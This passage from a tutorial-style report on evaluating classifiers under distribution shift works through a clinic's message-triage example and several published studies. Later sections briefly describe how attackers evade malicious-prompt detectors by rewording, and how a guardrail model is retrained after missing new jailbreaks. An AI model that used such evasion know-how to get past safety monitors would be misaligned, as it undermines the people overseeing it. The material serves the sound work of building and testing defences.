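Suppose, for example, that urgent messages in the clinic's lab set usually contain both symptom words and exclamation marks. One classifier relies on the words and another on the exclamation marks, and both detect 92% of urgent messages. Both also pass the invariance test, because typos and changed names affect neither cue. But voicemail transcripts contain no exclamation marks, so the second classifier will miss urgent voicemails that the first catches. The random seed may determine which classifier the developer gets.

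The clinic's developer can test for this by retraining the classifier ten times with different seeds and running each version on the labelled voicemail transcripts. If their detection rates ranged from 20% to 70%, the developer could choose a better version, but would then need new transcripts to measure its performance fairly. If the rates ranged only from 31% to 41%, another seed would not solve the problem, and the developer would need different training data or better transcripts.

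### The cause at the clinic

Voicemails could be harder to classify because the software transcribes them badly or because callers say different things from people who type. To separate these explanations, the clinic has staff read 200 urgent web messages aloud into the voicemail system. The classifier caught 170 of these messages (85%) when they were typed, but it catches only 90 (45%) from the transcripts, although the content is the same.

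Transcription therefore accounts for about 40 points of the 50-point gap between the two channels. The other 10 may come from what callers say, or from staff speaking more clearly than sick patients. Since the nurses would label a message the same way whether they read it or heard it, most of the voicemail failure is a covariate shift.

The developer could replace the transcription software or train the classifier on labelled transcripts. Finding 1,000 urgent voicemails by random sampling would mean labelling about 50,000, which would take more than 400 hours at 30 seconds each. Reading stored urgent messages into the voicemail system would be much quicker, but the recordings would lack the pauses, background noise and distress of real calls.

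The web form has a smaller problem, a detection rate of 85% compared with the lab's 92%. Most of the misses are short messages. The developer could label more short messages and retrain the classifier, and the nurses could check whether they and the lab agree on which short messages are urgent. Neither step would help with voicemail, so the clinic should measure the two channels separately when it retests the classifier.

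## Weighing the results and deciding

On an average day of 10,000 messages, the clinic's classifier misses 60 urgent ones and raises 980 false alarms, while the keyword rule misses 70 and raises 294. To choose between them, the clinic has to decide how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

### What each option costs

With $N$ messages, and with $\pi$, $d$ and $f$ again standing for the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate, the expected cost of an option is

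$$N\left[\pi(1-d)\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-\pi)f\,C_{\text{alarm}}\right],$$

which is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice, so the clinic can set the cost of a false alarm to 1. Suppose its staff agree that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. The table also shows what happens if they halve or double that ratio.

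| Option | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss = 25 | Cost if a miss = 50 | Cost if a miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 60 | 980 | 2,480 | 3,980 | 6,980 |
| Classifier, raised threshold | 80 | 294 | 2,294 | 4,294 | 8,294 |
| Keyword rule | 70 | 294 | 2,044 | 3,794 | 7,294 |
| No triage | 200 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

At a ratio of 50, the keyword rule has the lowest cost, beating the classifier by 186 false alarms a day. The classifier's lab rates would have given it a cost of 1,290, about a third of the rule's, so a clinic with only the lab results would have replaced the rule.

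Choosing by accuracy is a special case of this calculation. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that choosing the most accurate option is the same as minimising expected loss when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The clinic's most accurate option is to flag nothing, so that would be the right choice if the two errors were equally bad. Few clinics would accept that, yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 research conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed.

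The formula also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are, which is untrue if the nurses run out of time. Suppose they can promptly open 500 flagged messages a day. The rule flags 424, so they reach all 130 of the urgent ones it catches. The classifier flags 1,120, and if the nurses open them in order of arrival, they promptly reach only about 63 of the 140 urgent ones it catches. If they open the highest-scoring messages first instead, the clinic should compare the systems by how many urgent messages are in the first 500. Flores and colleagues treat such cases, where decisions compete for a fixed number of places, separately from those where the harms from each decision add up.

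### The break-even ratio

Compared with the rule, the classifier raises 686 more false alarms a day and misses 10 fewer urgent messages. The two options therefore cost the same when a miss is as bad as 68.6 false alarms. Above that ratio the classifier is cheaper, and below it the rule is. With subscripts $c$ for the classifier and $k$ for the keyword rule, the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(f_c-f_k)}{\pi(d_c-d_k)}=\frac{0.98\times0.07}{0.02\times0.05}=68.6.$$

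The base rate is part of this formula, so a pure label shift can change the decision even though the detection and false-positive rates stay the same. If 4% of messages were urgent during a flu season, the break-even ratio would fall to 33.6, and the classifier would be the better choice at a ratio of 50.

Medical researchers make the same comparison with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They express the cost ratio as a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would want treatment. At the clinic, it is the lowest chance of urgency at which a message deserves early reading. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the benefit $P$ of treating someone who has the disease and the loss $L$ from treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds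 the expected loss, which happens when the probability of disease is above

$$p_t=\frac{L}{L+P}.$$

A ratio of 50 gives a threshold probability of 1/51, or about 2.0%. The break-even ratio of 68.6 corresponds to 1.4%.

Staff may find it easier to answer a question about workload than to say how many times worse it is to miss an urgent message than to open a non-urgent one early. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, which makes a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The clinic could similarly ask its nurses how many messages they would open early to find one urgent one. It should ask before anyone sees the test results, so that nobody picks the ratio that favours a preferred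 system.

Decision curve analysis then calculates each option's net benefit,

$$\pi d-(1-\pi)f\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Net benefit converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true positives at the agreed ratio, then subtracts that number from the actual true positives. At a ratio of 50, the keyword rule is equivalent to catching 124 urgent messages a day with no false alarms, and the classifier is equivalent to catching 120. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit is a rescaled form of expected cost, so both methods rank the options in the same order.

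A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of thresholds, which helps when people disagree about costs. If the clinic's staff gave ratios from 30 to 100, the rule would win over part of the range and the classifier over the rest. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the cost over the plausible range. If every ratio from 30 to 100 were equally likely, the average would be 4,880 for the classifier and 4,844 for the rule, almost a tie. (Their version also adjusts the classifier's threshold to suit each ratio, whereas these figures keep it fixed.)

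Sometimes nobody will say how many false alarms a miss is worth. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, infer such preferences from an existing decision by assuming that it was the best choice at the time. At the clinic, this gives only loose limits. Choosing the keyword rule over no triage implies that a miss is worth more than 2.3 false alarms, and choosing it over reading every message early implies fewer than 136. Either the rule or the classifier could be best within those limits.

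Zheng and colleagues also argue that an organisation should replace an existing decision only when the best alternative is better by more than a stated tolerance, since switching has costs. At a ratio of 75, the classifier would save the clinic 64 false alarms a day. If installing and maintaining it cost the equivalent of 100 false alarms a day, the clinic should keep the rule.

### How sure the clinic can be

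The test contained 400 urgent messages. The classifier and the rule both caught 230 of them and both missed 90. The classifier alone caught 50, and the rule alone caught 30. The classifier therefore caught 20 more messages than the rule, a lead of 5 percentage points.

If the systems were equally good at detection, each of the 80 messages on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30, in either direction, would then occur about 3% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 0.6 to 9.4 points, but if many messages came from the same patients, the interval could be wider and include zero.

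So the classifier probably detects more urgent messages, but that does not make it the better choice, because the test does not count the extra false alarms. At a ratio of 50, the classifier needs a lead of 6.9 points to make up for them. With a normal approximation and no prior opinion about the lead, the chance that the true lead is that large is only about 20%. At a ratio of 100, a lead of 3.4 points would be enough, and the chance would rise to about 76%.

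The test also gives every urgent message equal weight. Suppose the 30 messages that only the rule caught came mostly from people with chest pain, and the 50 that only the classifier caught came mostly from people running out of medicine. If missing one of the 30 did more than 1.67 times as much harm as missing one of the 50, the classifier's advantage would disappear even before counting false alarms. A senior nurse could read all 80 messages in less than an hour and judge how the harms compare.

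Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that someone who has to decide now should take the option with the highest expected net benefit, whatever its $p$ value. In their invented example, researchers test a cancer model on 600 patients and find that it would spare 9 in 100 an unnecessary biopsy, after allowing for missed cancers. The result falls just short of significance ($p=0.058$). Insisting on significance would require a study four or five times as large, and doctors would meanwhile keep using the option with the worse expected outcome.

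This argument applies to the clinic because postponing the decision means choosing to keep the keyword rule, which also misses cases. But the calculation accounts only for sampling error, not for an unrepresentative sample or an overlooked harm or expense. Vickers and colleagues also require good statistical evidence for a model before including it in the comparison.

Uncertainty about the results can help the clinic decide whether more research is worthwhile. At a ratio of 50, choosing the rule now would be a mistake if the classifier turned out to be better. Averaged over all the possibilities, knowing the true lead would save the clinic about 25 false alarms a day, or about 150 hours a year if each takes a nurse one minute. Labelling another 20,000 messages would take almost 170 hours and would only narrow the interval, so a larger test would be hard to justify unless the clinic expected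 to use the answer for several years.

### Three decision rules

So far, the clinic has used only its realistic test. There are at least three ways to combine that test with the robustness checks.

Under the realistic-test rule, performance on labelled real inputs determines whether the classifier is deployed, and robustness checks serve only to find faults. The main argument for this rule is that nothing else measures the errors users will experience. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) supports a version of this claim for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. Good average performance does not guarantee good performance on each class. If the shift can take any form, a labelled sample from the new setting can provide that guarantee, but unlabelled data cannot. The paper allows an exception when someone has verified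 that the shift has a particular structure, such as a pure label shift.

The gate rule requires a classifier to pass every test, so a high average cannot make up for a dangerous weakness on one of them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found something similar for language models that make decisions and abstain when unsure. The researchers set one abstention threshold using familiar data and another using data that imitated a shift. Applying the stricter of the two gave the fewest cases in which the error rate exceeded its limit. They say this finding was made after the fact and needs confirmation. They also recommend reporting coverage, because a system that always abstains never exceeds the limit.

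A gate has the same weakness, since a clinic that refuses every classifier will never release a bad one. Adding gates also makes a good classifier more likely to fail one by chance. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail a good classifier 5% of the time, the clinic would refuse about 40% of good classifiers. It would then keep using the keyword rule, which might itself fail several of the tests.

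The weighting rule adds up the results after weighting each condition by how often it occurs and how much harm an error does there:

$$\text{expected cost per input}=\sum_i w_i\,e_i\,c_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of inputs in condition $i$, $e_i$ the error rate there and $c_i$ the cost of an error. Google's developers used a weighted error in testing misuse detectors for Gemini.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed a detailed version without the costs. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each cell, and weight each error rate by how common the cell is in use. They measure errors against the true label, so predictions that are consistent but wrong still count as errors.

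Weighting can change the error a great deal. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it lowered the average error over the 170,000 most common cells from 10.7% to 3.7%. In a simpler example with points on a square, it raised the error from 0.30% to 0.49% because the classifier made most of its mistakes where inputs were common. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so Zhao and colleagues test only the most common cells and suggest assuming, if necessary, that the classifier is always wrong in the rest.

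The weighting rule also needs estimates of harm, which published tests rarely provide. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 AI safety benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

### Ordinary use, attackers and rare events

In ordinary use, all three decision rules lead the clinic to reject the classifier. It does worse than the keyword rule on real messages, so it loses under the realistic-test rule and fails a gate that requires it to beat the incumbent. The weighting rule leads to the same result as the realistic test, because typos and unusual wording already appear in the real sample as often as patients produce them.

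The rules give different answers if a later version beats the keyword rule on real messages but changes its prediction on 10% of reworded lab messages, above the 5% limit the clinic had set. The clinic would refuse the version under the gate rule and release it under the other two. Refusal is hard to defend here, since the realistic test already includes the ways patients write and the keyword rule would do badly on the same lab check. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the related point that developers can waste their testing budgets on finding failures that users will hardly ever meet. Still, a sample of 400 urgent messages can miss a rare fault, so the clinic should look at the messages whose predictions changed before it dismisses the failure.

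Past traffic is a poor guide to how well a detector will perform if attackers adapt. Suppose a detector for malicious prompts catches 90% of ordinary attacks and 30% of carefully reworded ones. Attackers currently reword only 10% of their prompts, so the detector catches 84% overall. After its release, attackers learn that rewording works and do it 80% of the time. The detector now catches 42% overall, even though it catches the same share of each kind of attack as before.

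Both the realistic-test rule and the weighting rule would have predicted 84% if the tester had used last month's traffic. The weighting rule gives a better answer if the tester weights each kind of attack by its expected share after attackers respond to the release. If rewording is easy and attackers share what they learn, reworded prompts could make up close to 100% of attacks. The tester can avoid guessing the exact figure by making deployment depend on the result of a realistic attack. A classifier that fails this test should still be compared with any existing filter, which may be even easier to evade.

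The realistic test may not cover rare, severe events. Suppose that once in ten years, a contaminated batch of a common heart drug leads to 3,000 urgent messages within a few days, and the test contains no such messages. Staff write some examples, and the classifier catches 10% of them while the keyword rule catches 60%. At those rates, the classifier would miss 1,500 more urgent messages than the keyword rule in each such event.

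Suppose also that the clinic considers a miss as harmful as 80 false alarms, which makes the classifier better by the equivalent of 114 false alarms on an ordinary day. If a miss during the event is no more harmful than usual, the extra misses average out to the equivalent of 33 false alarms a day over ten years, and the classifier is still the better choice. If a miss during the event is five times as harmful as usual, the average rises to 164 and the keyword rule is better. If those misses are that harmful but the event happens only once in thirty years, the average falls to 55 and the classifier is better again.

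The clinic would ignore this event under the realistic-test rule, and would refuse the classifier under the gate rule however unlikely the event was. The weighting rule requires the clinic to state its assumptions, but the answer depends on two figures that nobody knows well, and a month of traffic is too short to show how often something happens in a decade.

A robustness result should therefore get more weight than the tested condition's current share of traffic when people will respond to the classifier by producing more of the inputs it gets wrong, when errors under that condition are unusually harmful, or when the clinic knows the condition will become more common, for instance because it plans to introduce voicemail. The weighting rule already accounts for all three. Gates are useful for the few conditions whose frequency is too uncertain to estimate, or where the clinic considers a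 failure unacceptable whatever the classifier's benefits. A pass mark set by law is also a gate, regardless of the expected harm from errors.

### Why a failed check can block release

The weighted sum also explains why passing and failing a robustness check have different consequences. A serious failure under a condition that will occur in use makes one term large, and because no term is negative, the total must be at least that large. If that term alone exceeds the incumbent's total, no other test result can justify deploying the classifier.

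Passing a robustness check shows only that one term of the sum is small. The clinic's classifier had a flip rate of 3% when the developer reworded typed messages, but that check didn't measure how it performs on voicemail. To justify release, the clinic needs evidence that the whole sum is lower than the incumbent's, and that evidence has to cover all the common or harmful conditions together. A realistic test provides most of that evidence in one step.

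Not every failure is large enough to block release. On voicemail, the classifier misses 39 urgent messages a day and raises 637 false alarms, for a weighted error of 2,587 when each miss counts as 50 false alarms. That is terrible for 30% of the traffic, but it is below the keyword rule's total of 3,794. The classifier becomes worse than the rule only when the web form's 1,393 is added. If it had missed 10 urgent web messages instead of 21, its total would have been 3,430, and it would have beaten the rule despite failing on voicemail.

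The argument also depends on the failed check representing inputs the classifier will receive. A failure on altered messages that no patient would write has a weight near zero, so it cannot block release by itself.

### A roll-out rule from two mines

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) give an unusually explicit gate rule in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. Their classifier locates people in an underground mine, where satellite navigation does not work. Minerals and the shape of the tunnels distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place. A neural network takes up to 14 seconds of readings from a smartphone's magnetic sensor and predicts which section of tunnel the person is walking through and, usually, in which direction.

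The data came from a historic silver mine, divided into 95 location classes, and a former uranium mine, divided into 40. The classifier's score is its precision, the share of its predictions of a given location that are correct, averaged over all locations. Random guessing would score about 0.01 (1/95) in the silver mine.

The researchers tested the classifier in four stages, each closer to the conditions of use. The first used a random split, so recordings from the same phones and people appeared in both the training and test data. The second tested it on a phone that contributed no training data, and the third on both a new phone and a new person. The fourth used recordings made in the silver mine 34 months later, on a phone model that did not exist when the researchers collected the training data. By then, only 42 of the original 95 classes were accessible.

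For 112 configurations that the researchers trained under each of the first three conditions, median precision was 0.99 with a random split, 0.80 with a new phone and 0.53 with a new person. Within the same configuration, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. One reason was leakage. The program cut each recording into overlapping windows, and neighbouring windows could share 99.86% of their readings, so a random split put near-copies of test examples in the training data.

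The random split was also a poor guide for choosing between configurations. Among the 96 that used informative inputs, the random-split ranking barely correlated with the rankings for a new phone or a new person, although those two rankings agreed closely with each other (0.82). Adding data about how the user held the phone usually improved results on the random split, but for the more informative magnetic inputs it worsened results on new phones and people. Platte and colleagues therefore report the random-split result only as an upper limit and never use it to approve a release.

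The researchers' roll-out rule allows for differences between training runs. They trained each candidate many times on the same data and found the 5% quantile of its scores, the level that 95% of runs exceed. At every stage after the random split, this quantile must be greater than a chosen multiple of the chance level. They tried multiples of 5 and 10.

| New condition in the silver mine | Repeated runs | 5% quantile of precision | Pass mark (10 times chance) |
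|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 299 | 0.949 | 0.105 |
| Person and phone | 71 | 0.654 | 0.105 |
| 34 months later | 299 | 0.392 | 0.238 |

The last stage also limits how often the classifier places people in parts of the mine that are no longer accessible, because the precision for the remaining 42 classes would not reveal these errors. A random guess would name an inaccessible location 56% of the time. The 95% quantile of the classifier's share of such predictions must be below half that, or 28%, and the candidate's was 20%. The candidates in both mines passed every stage that the researchers tested.

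One configuration shows why they did not use the mean. In 34 of its 77 runs on the new-phone test, training collapsed and the model predicted the same location for every input. The other 43 runs scored between 0.07 and 0.75. The mean was 0.325, far above the pass mark of 0.105 and significantly better than chance on a standard test. But the 5% quantile was 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the chance level. Anyone who trained this configuration once and installed the model without checking it would have had a 44% chance of getting a useless one.

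Without further assumptions, it takes at least 59 runs to set a lower limit on the 5% quantile with 95% confidence. Each run has a 95% chance of exceeding the true quantile, so all 59 exceed it less than 5% of the time, and the lowest score can serve as the limit. For one candidate, 59 runs would take 22 hours on a graphics processor. Even then, the rule can overlook rare failures. Another configuration scored about 0.94 in most runs but only about 0.70 in 8 of 282 (2.8%), which was too few to affect the 5% quantile much.

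The pass mark, ten times chance, is the weakest part of the rule. With 42 possible locations, a classifier can pass with a precision of only 0.24. After 34 months, the passing candidate's precision was about 0.4. When such models placed someone in the wrong section, the typical error was four sections, nominally about 100 metres. Whether that helps a rescue team depends on the consequences of searching the wrong tunnel and on how the team would otherwise find people. The rule includes neither, and it compares the classifier with random guessing instead of the team's existing method.

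Platte and colleagues also applied the rule after the fact, to data from two people in each mine, and the final stage relied on two walks. They found that the choice of locations affected the results much more than chance variation in training did. Varying which of the 42 locations counted in the average gave an interval of 0.33 to 0.48 for the candidate's precision after 34 months. For stable configurations, the middle half of repeated runs covered a range only 0.012 to 0.015 wide.

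The rule is less useful to a team that can test the one model it will ship, because the 5% quantile measures the risk that a new training run will turn out badly. A test on realistic data would immediately expose a finished model that gives the same answer to every input. The team could then discard that model and train another, as long as it evaluated its final choice on fresh data. The 34 collapsed runs would inconvenience such a team during development without endangering users.

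Platte and colleagues reject a single run as evidence for release, and the uranium mine is a good example. One run of a configuration scored 0.825 on the new-phone test, while 78 repeats had a median of 0.648 and hardly varied. They could not tell whether the first run was lucky or whether an unrecorded difference in the test had raised its score. Repeating the training revealed the discrepancy, but if the team intends to ship that first model, the direct way to resolve it is to test the same model again on new data.

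The quantile is more useful when the team will not test every model it ships. If the clinic's developer retrained the classifier every month, or trained a separate version for each clinic, the clinic would be approving a training process and would need to know how often that process produces a bad model.

A developer who ships one fixed model to many clinics could apply the same idea to clinics instead of training runs, by estimating the level of performance the model reaches at all but the worst 5% of them. Testing at 59 randomly chosen clinics would give a lower limit for this level, although sampling error at each clinic would make it less exact. At 20,000 labelled messages per clinic, that would take more than a million labels. Testing at ten clinics would cost far less, but there would be a 60% chance that none of them was among the worst 5%.

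## Restricted release, staged release and monitoring

Across all the clinic's messages, the classifier costs slightly more than the keyword rule, but about two thirds of its errors are on voicemail. The clinic may therefore be able to use the classifier for only some messages, provided it keeps checking that this works.

### Narrowing the scope

Narrowing the scope helps when the errors concentrate in a slice that software can recognise before the classifier makes a prediction. It suits unfamiliar inputs such as voicemail, but not errors that occur at the same rate everywhere. The clinic needs results for both the classifier and the incumbent in each slice, because the incumbent may do even worse where the classifier does badly.

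The portal records each message's channel, so the clinic can send web messages to the classifier and voicemail to the keyword rule. On an average day, the classifier misses 21 urgent web messages and raises 343 false alarms. If the rule keeps its overall detection rate of 65% and false-alarm rate of 3% on voicemail, it misses 21 of the 60 urgent voicemails and raises about 88 false alarms. Together, they have 42 misses and about 431 false alarms a day. If each miss counts as 50 false alarms, the total is equivalent to about 2,531 false alarms.

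The split has 28 fewer misses than the rule alone and 137 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Staff who disagree about whether a miss is 25, 50 or 100 times as bad would all choose the split.

The rule's rates on voicemail are assumed, though. Poor transcription could hurt the rule too, since it can't match "chest pain" if the software wrote "just pain". The tester can check this by counting the labelled messages by channel. Suppose the rule caught 72 of the 120 urgent voicemails in the test (60%) and 188 of the 280 urgent web messages (67%).

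| Option | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Cost if a miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for everything | 60 | 980 | 3,980 |
| Keyword rule for everything | 70 | 294 | 3,794 |
| Split, using the rule's overall detection rate | 42 | 431 | 2,531 |
| Split, using the rule's rate on voicemail | 45 | 431 | 2,681 |

The break-even ratio rises to 5.5, which hardly affects the decision. The rule's true detection rate on voicemail could still be 65%, because the interval around 60% runs from about 51% to 69%.

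The nurses' time matters more. The split flags about 586 messages a day. If the nurses can promptly open only 500 of these and take them in order of arrival, they reach about 132 urgent messages, barely more than the 130 they reach with the rule alone. The clinic could find another hour and a half of nurse time a day. Otherwise, the nurses could open all the flagged voicemails first, then the flagged web messages from highest score to lowest.

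A scope limit can also fail after release. If the portal adds a dictation button to its web form, transcribed speech will arrive through a channel the clinic has approved. The clinic should define the scope as typed messages and have the software enforce it.

### Confirming the scope on new messages

Anyone who examines enough slices will find some where a classifier looks good by luck. Suppose the true detection rate is 70% everywhere, and the tester divides 400 urgent messages into 20 slices of 20. If the clinic uses the classifier only on slices where it caught at least 15, it will keep about eight slices, with an average detection rate of about 80%. On new messages from the same slices, the rate will return to 70%.

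Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured a similar effect in systems that abstain when unsure and must reach a target precision in every group of inputs. A designer can merge small groups so that each has enough labelled data, and the choice of groups affects how much traffic the system is allowed to answer (its coverage). In simulations, the researchers built several candidate groupings and chose the one with the highest estimated coverage. When they chose using the same labels they had used to build the candidates, they overestimated its coverage by 0.34 on average. Using separate labels for the choice reduced the overestimate to 0.05, although luck was not the only source of error in these estimates.

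The clinic's case is stronger than the example with 20 slices because the lab set contained no voicemail, which explains the difference between the clinic's channels. But the 85% detection rate on web messages comes from the same data that suggested the split, so the clinic should measure it again on new data.

This need not take long. At a ratio of 50, the classifier makes up for its extra false alarms if it detects about 2 percentage points more of the urgent web messages than the rule does. In the test, it detected 18 points more. A new random sample of 5,000 web messages would contain about 100 urgent ones and take about 42 hours to label. If the classifier still led by 18 points, the interval for its lead would run from about 10 to 25 points, well above the required 2.

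### Abstaining

Abstention can help when errors are scattered across slices but the classifier's score shows which messages are doubtful. Justifying it requires measuring, on labelled real inputs, what share of the errors fall among those messages.

Suppose the clinic's classifier abstains on the 2,000 messages a day with scores closest to its threshold, and nurses read all of them early. In a good case, these include 45 of the 60 urgent messages it would have missed and 700 of its 980 false alarms. In a bad case, the scores are unrelated to the errors, so these messages include about as many errors as 2,000 chosen at random.

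| | Misses | Routine messages read early | Cost if a miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 60 | 980 | 3,980 |
| Abstention finds most errors | 15 | 2,220 | 2,970 |
| Abstention is unrelated to errors | 48 | 2,744 | 5,144 |

Even the good case takes more nurse time than the split system. At a minute each, the 2,000 daily messages would take nurses 33 hours.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an ideal one that abstains on its errors first. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs and answers a share $c$ of them, the highest accuracy it can have on the inputs it answers is

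$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

The clinic's classifier is 89.6% accurate. At 80% coverage, perfect abstention would remove every error, and at 95% coverage it would raise accuracy to 94.3%. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy at the same coverage the selective classification gap. Like accuracy, it counts all errors equally.

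One cause of the gap is that the classifier gives some errors higher confidence scores than some correct answers. Developers often recalibrate these scores so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. But a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't help, because at any given coverage the classifier would abstain on the same inputs as before. Temperature scaling, a common method that can change the order slightly, left the gap largely unchanged in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on photographs. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed it most.

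They also tested the classifiers under distribution shift, using corrupted photographs and tumour slides from a new hospital. As the shift grew, accuracy fell further below the ideal. The classifiers were making errors with high confidence, so abstention no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones. Abstention therefore cannot be relied on to protect a classifier from unfamiliar inputs. At the clinic, a transcript that has lost the words "chest pain" may look like an ordinary request for an appointment, so the classifier may not abstain.

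A dishonest developer can also misuse abstention. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) showed that someone can manipulate a model's confidence to hide errors or deny service while keeping its accuracy high. A buyer should therefore ask how often the classifier abstains in each slice of the data, as well as how accurate it is when it answers.

### Passing doubtful cases on

When the classifier abstains, a person or another model has to decide. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute handles most inputs and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger model, as in Google's misuse detectors for Gemini. Passing inputs on works if the person or stronger model can recognise what the classifier can't. Developers need to test this on the doubtful inputs specifically, because a model that is 95% accurate overall may do much worse on the hardest fifth of inputs.

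The stronger model can correct only the cases it receives. If the clinic's classifier labels 39 of the day's 200 urgent messages as non-urgent with high confidence, and so doesn't pass them on, the detection rate can't exceed 80.5%, even if the stronger model makes no mistakes.

The second reader may also lack the same information as the classifier. A nurse who reads a garbled voicemail transcript can't see the missing words either, so she needs to hear the recording. At a minute each, listening to all 3,000 of a day's voicemails would take 50 hours. If the transcription software gives each transcript a confidence score, the nurses could listen to the 300 voicemails with the lowest scores in five hours. The clinic would first have to check that those 300 include most of the bad transcripts.

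### What a selective classifier can promise under shift

Some organisations want a guarantee that a selective classifier's answers are right at least, say, 90% of the time. Priye and colleagues study certificates of this kind for precision, which they define as the share of answered inputs that the classifier answers correctly.

Let $n$ be the number of test inputs the classifier answered in a group, $E$ the number it got wrong, and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable error rate. If there are $J$ groups and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that any certificate is wrong, a group receives its certificate when

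$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le E\big)\le \delta/J.$$

A classifier with an error rate of exactly $\alpha$ would very rarely make so few errors. For one group with $\alpha$ = 10% and $\delta$ = 5%, 29 error-free answers are enough, because $0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%.

Real classifiers make errors, so they need larger tests. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 answered inputs for an 80% chance of a certificate. With 50 groups, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, very close to the limit, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

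At the clinic, the most useful certificate would cover messages the classifier marks as routine. About 0.32% of those web messages are actually urgent. To have the same 80% chance of certifying that this share is below 0.5%, the clinic would need roughly 8,500 labels.

Stricter targets also reduce coverage. In one experiment, a language model chose which software tool to call, and a certified gate decided whether to carry out the call. The gate could let through 79% of calls with a precision target of 80%, but only 17% with a target of 90%. A content moderation classifier kept 97% coverage at the stricter target. Priye and colleagues used one trained model for each task, so these figures describe those models rather than the tasks in general.

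The guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. The researchers used CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, to test the effect of changing that distribution. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match nothing the assistant can do. When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests in the evaluation data from about 6% to 30% without changing the abstention threshold, precision fell to 0.753, below the target of 0.90.

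They then reweighted the calibration data, the labelled examples used to set the threshold, to match the new mix.

| Method, with 30% of requests out of scope | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 0.753 | Not stated |
| Reweighting with the exact new mix | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweighting with an estimated mix | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting with the exact mix restored the promised precision, but the assistant could then answer fewer than half of the requests. A developer would rarely know the exact mix, and reweighting with an estimated mix missed the target.

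Estimated weights can fail more completely than this. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) trained a program to tell old inputs from new ones and used its outputs as weights. For three of four safety classifiers, the program separated the two sets perfectly and gave every old input the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect and there was no warning. Describing each input with only 32 numbers restored useful weights for two of these classifiers on the one type of shift where Leong tried it.

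Reweighting can't correct for a shift that changes which answers are right. Priye and colleagues simulated such a shift by turning a share of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 0.913, with coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no threshold met the requirements for a certificate, so the system abstained on everything.

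### Retraining and testing again

Retraining on real inputs addresses unfamiliar inputs and changed labels more directly than the other options. It needs labelled examples of the inputs that caused the failure, and then separate examples for a new test. If the clinic's developer retrains the classifier on voicemail, a new test with 120 urgent voicemails would require labelling about 6,000 messages, or 50 hours' work. The developer should also repeat the web test, since training on voicemail could make the classifier worse at typed messages.

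*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Sangfor retrains its guardrail this way in production. The guardrail is a small language model that screens the requests sent to a larger model and that model's replies. A new round of training can start when the guardrail misses a new jailbreak, which is a way of disguising a harmful request, or a harmful subject that it never learned to recognise. For a new jailbreak, security staff collect at least 30 examples.

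To find new subjects, a program converts each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures its average distance from the ten closest training examples. It flags conversations whose average distance is greater than that of 99% of the training examples, measured the same way. When at least 30 flagged conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

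Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking every mention of it. The program then retrains the guardrail, giving more weight to the kind of error it currently makes. Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40–90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

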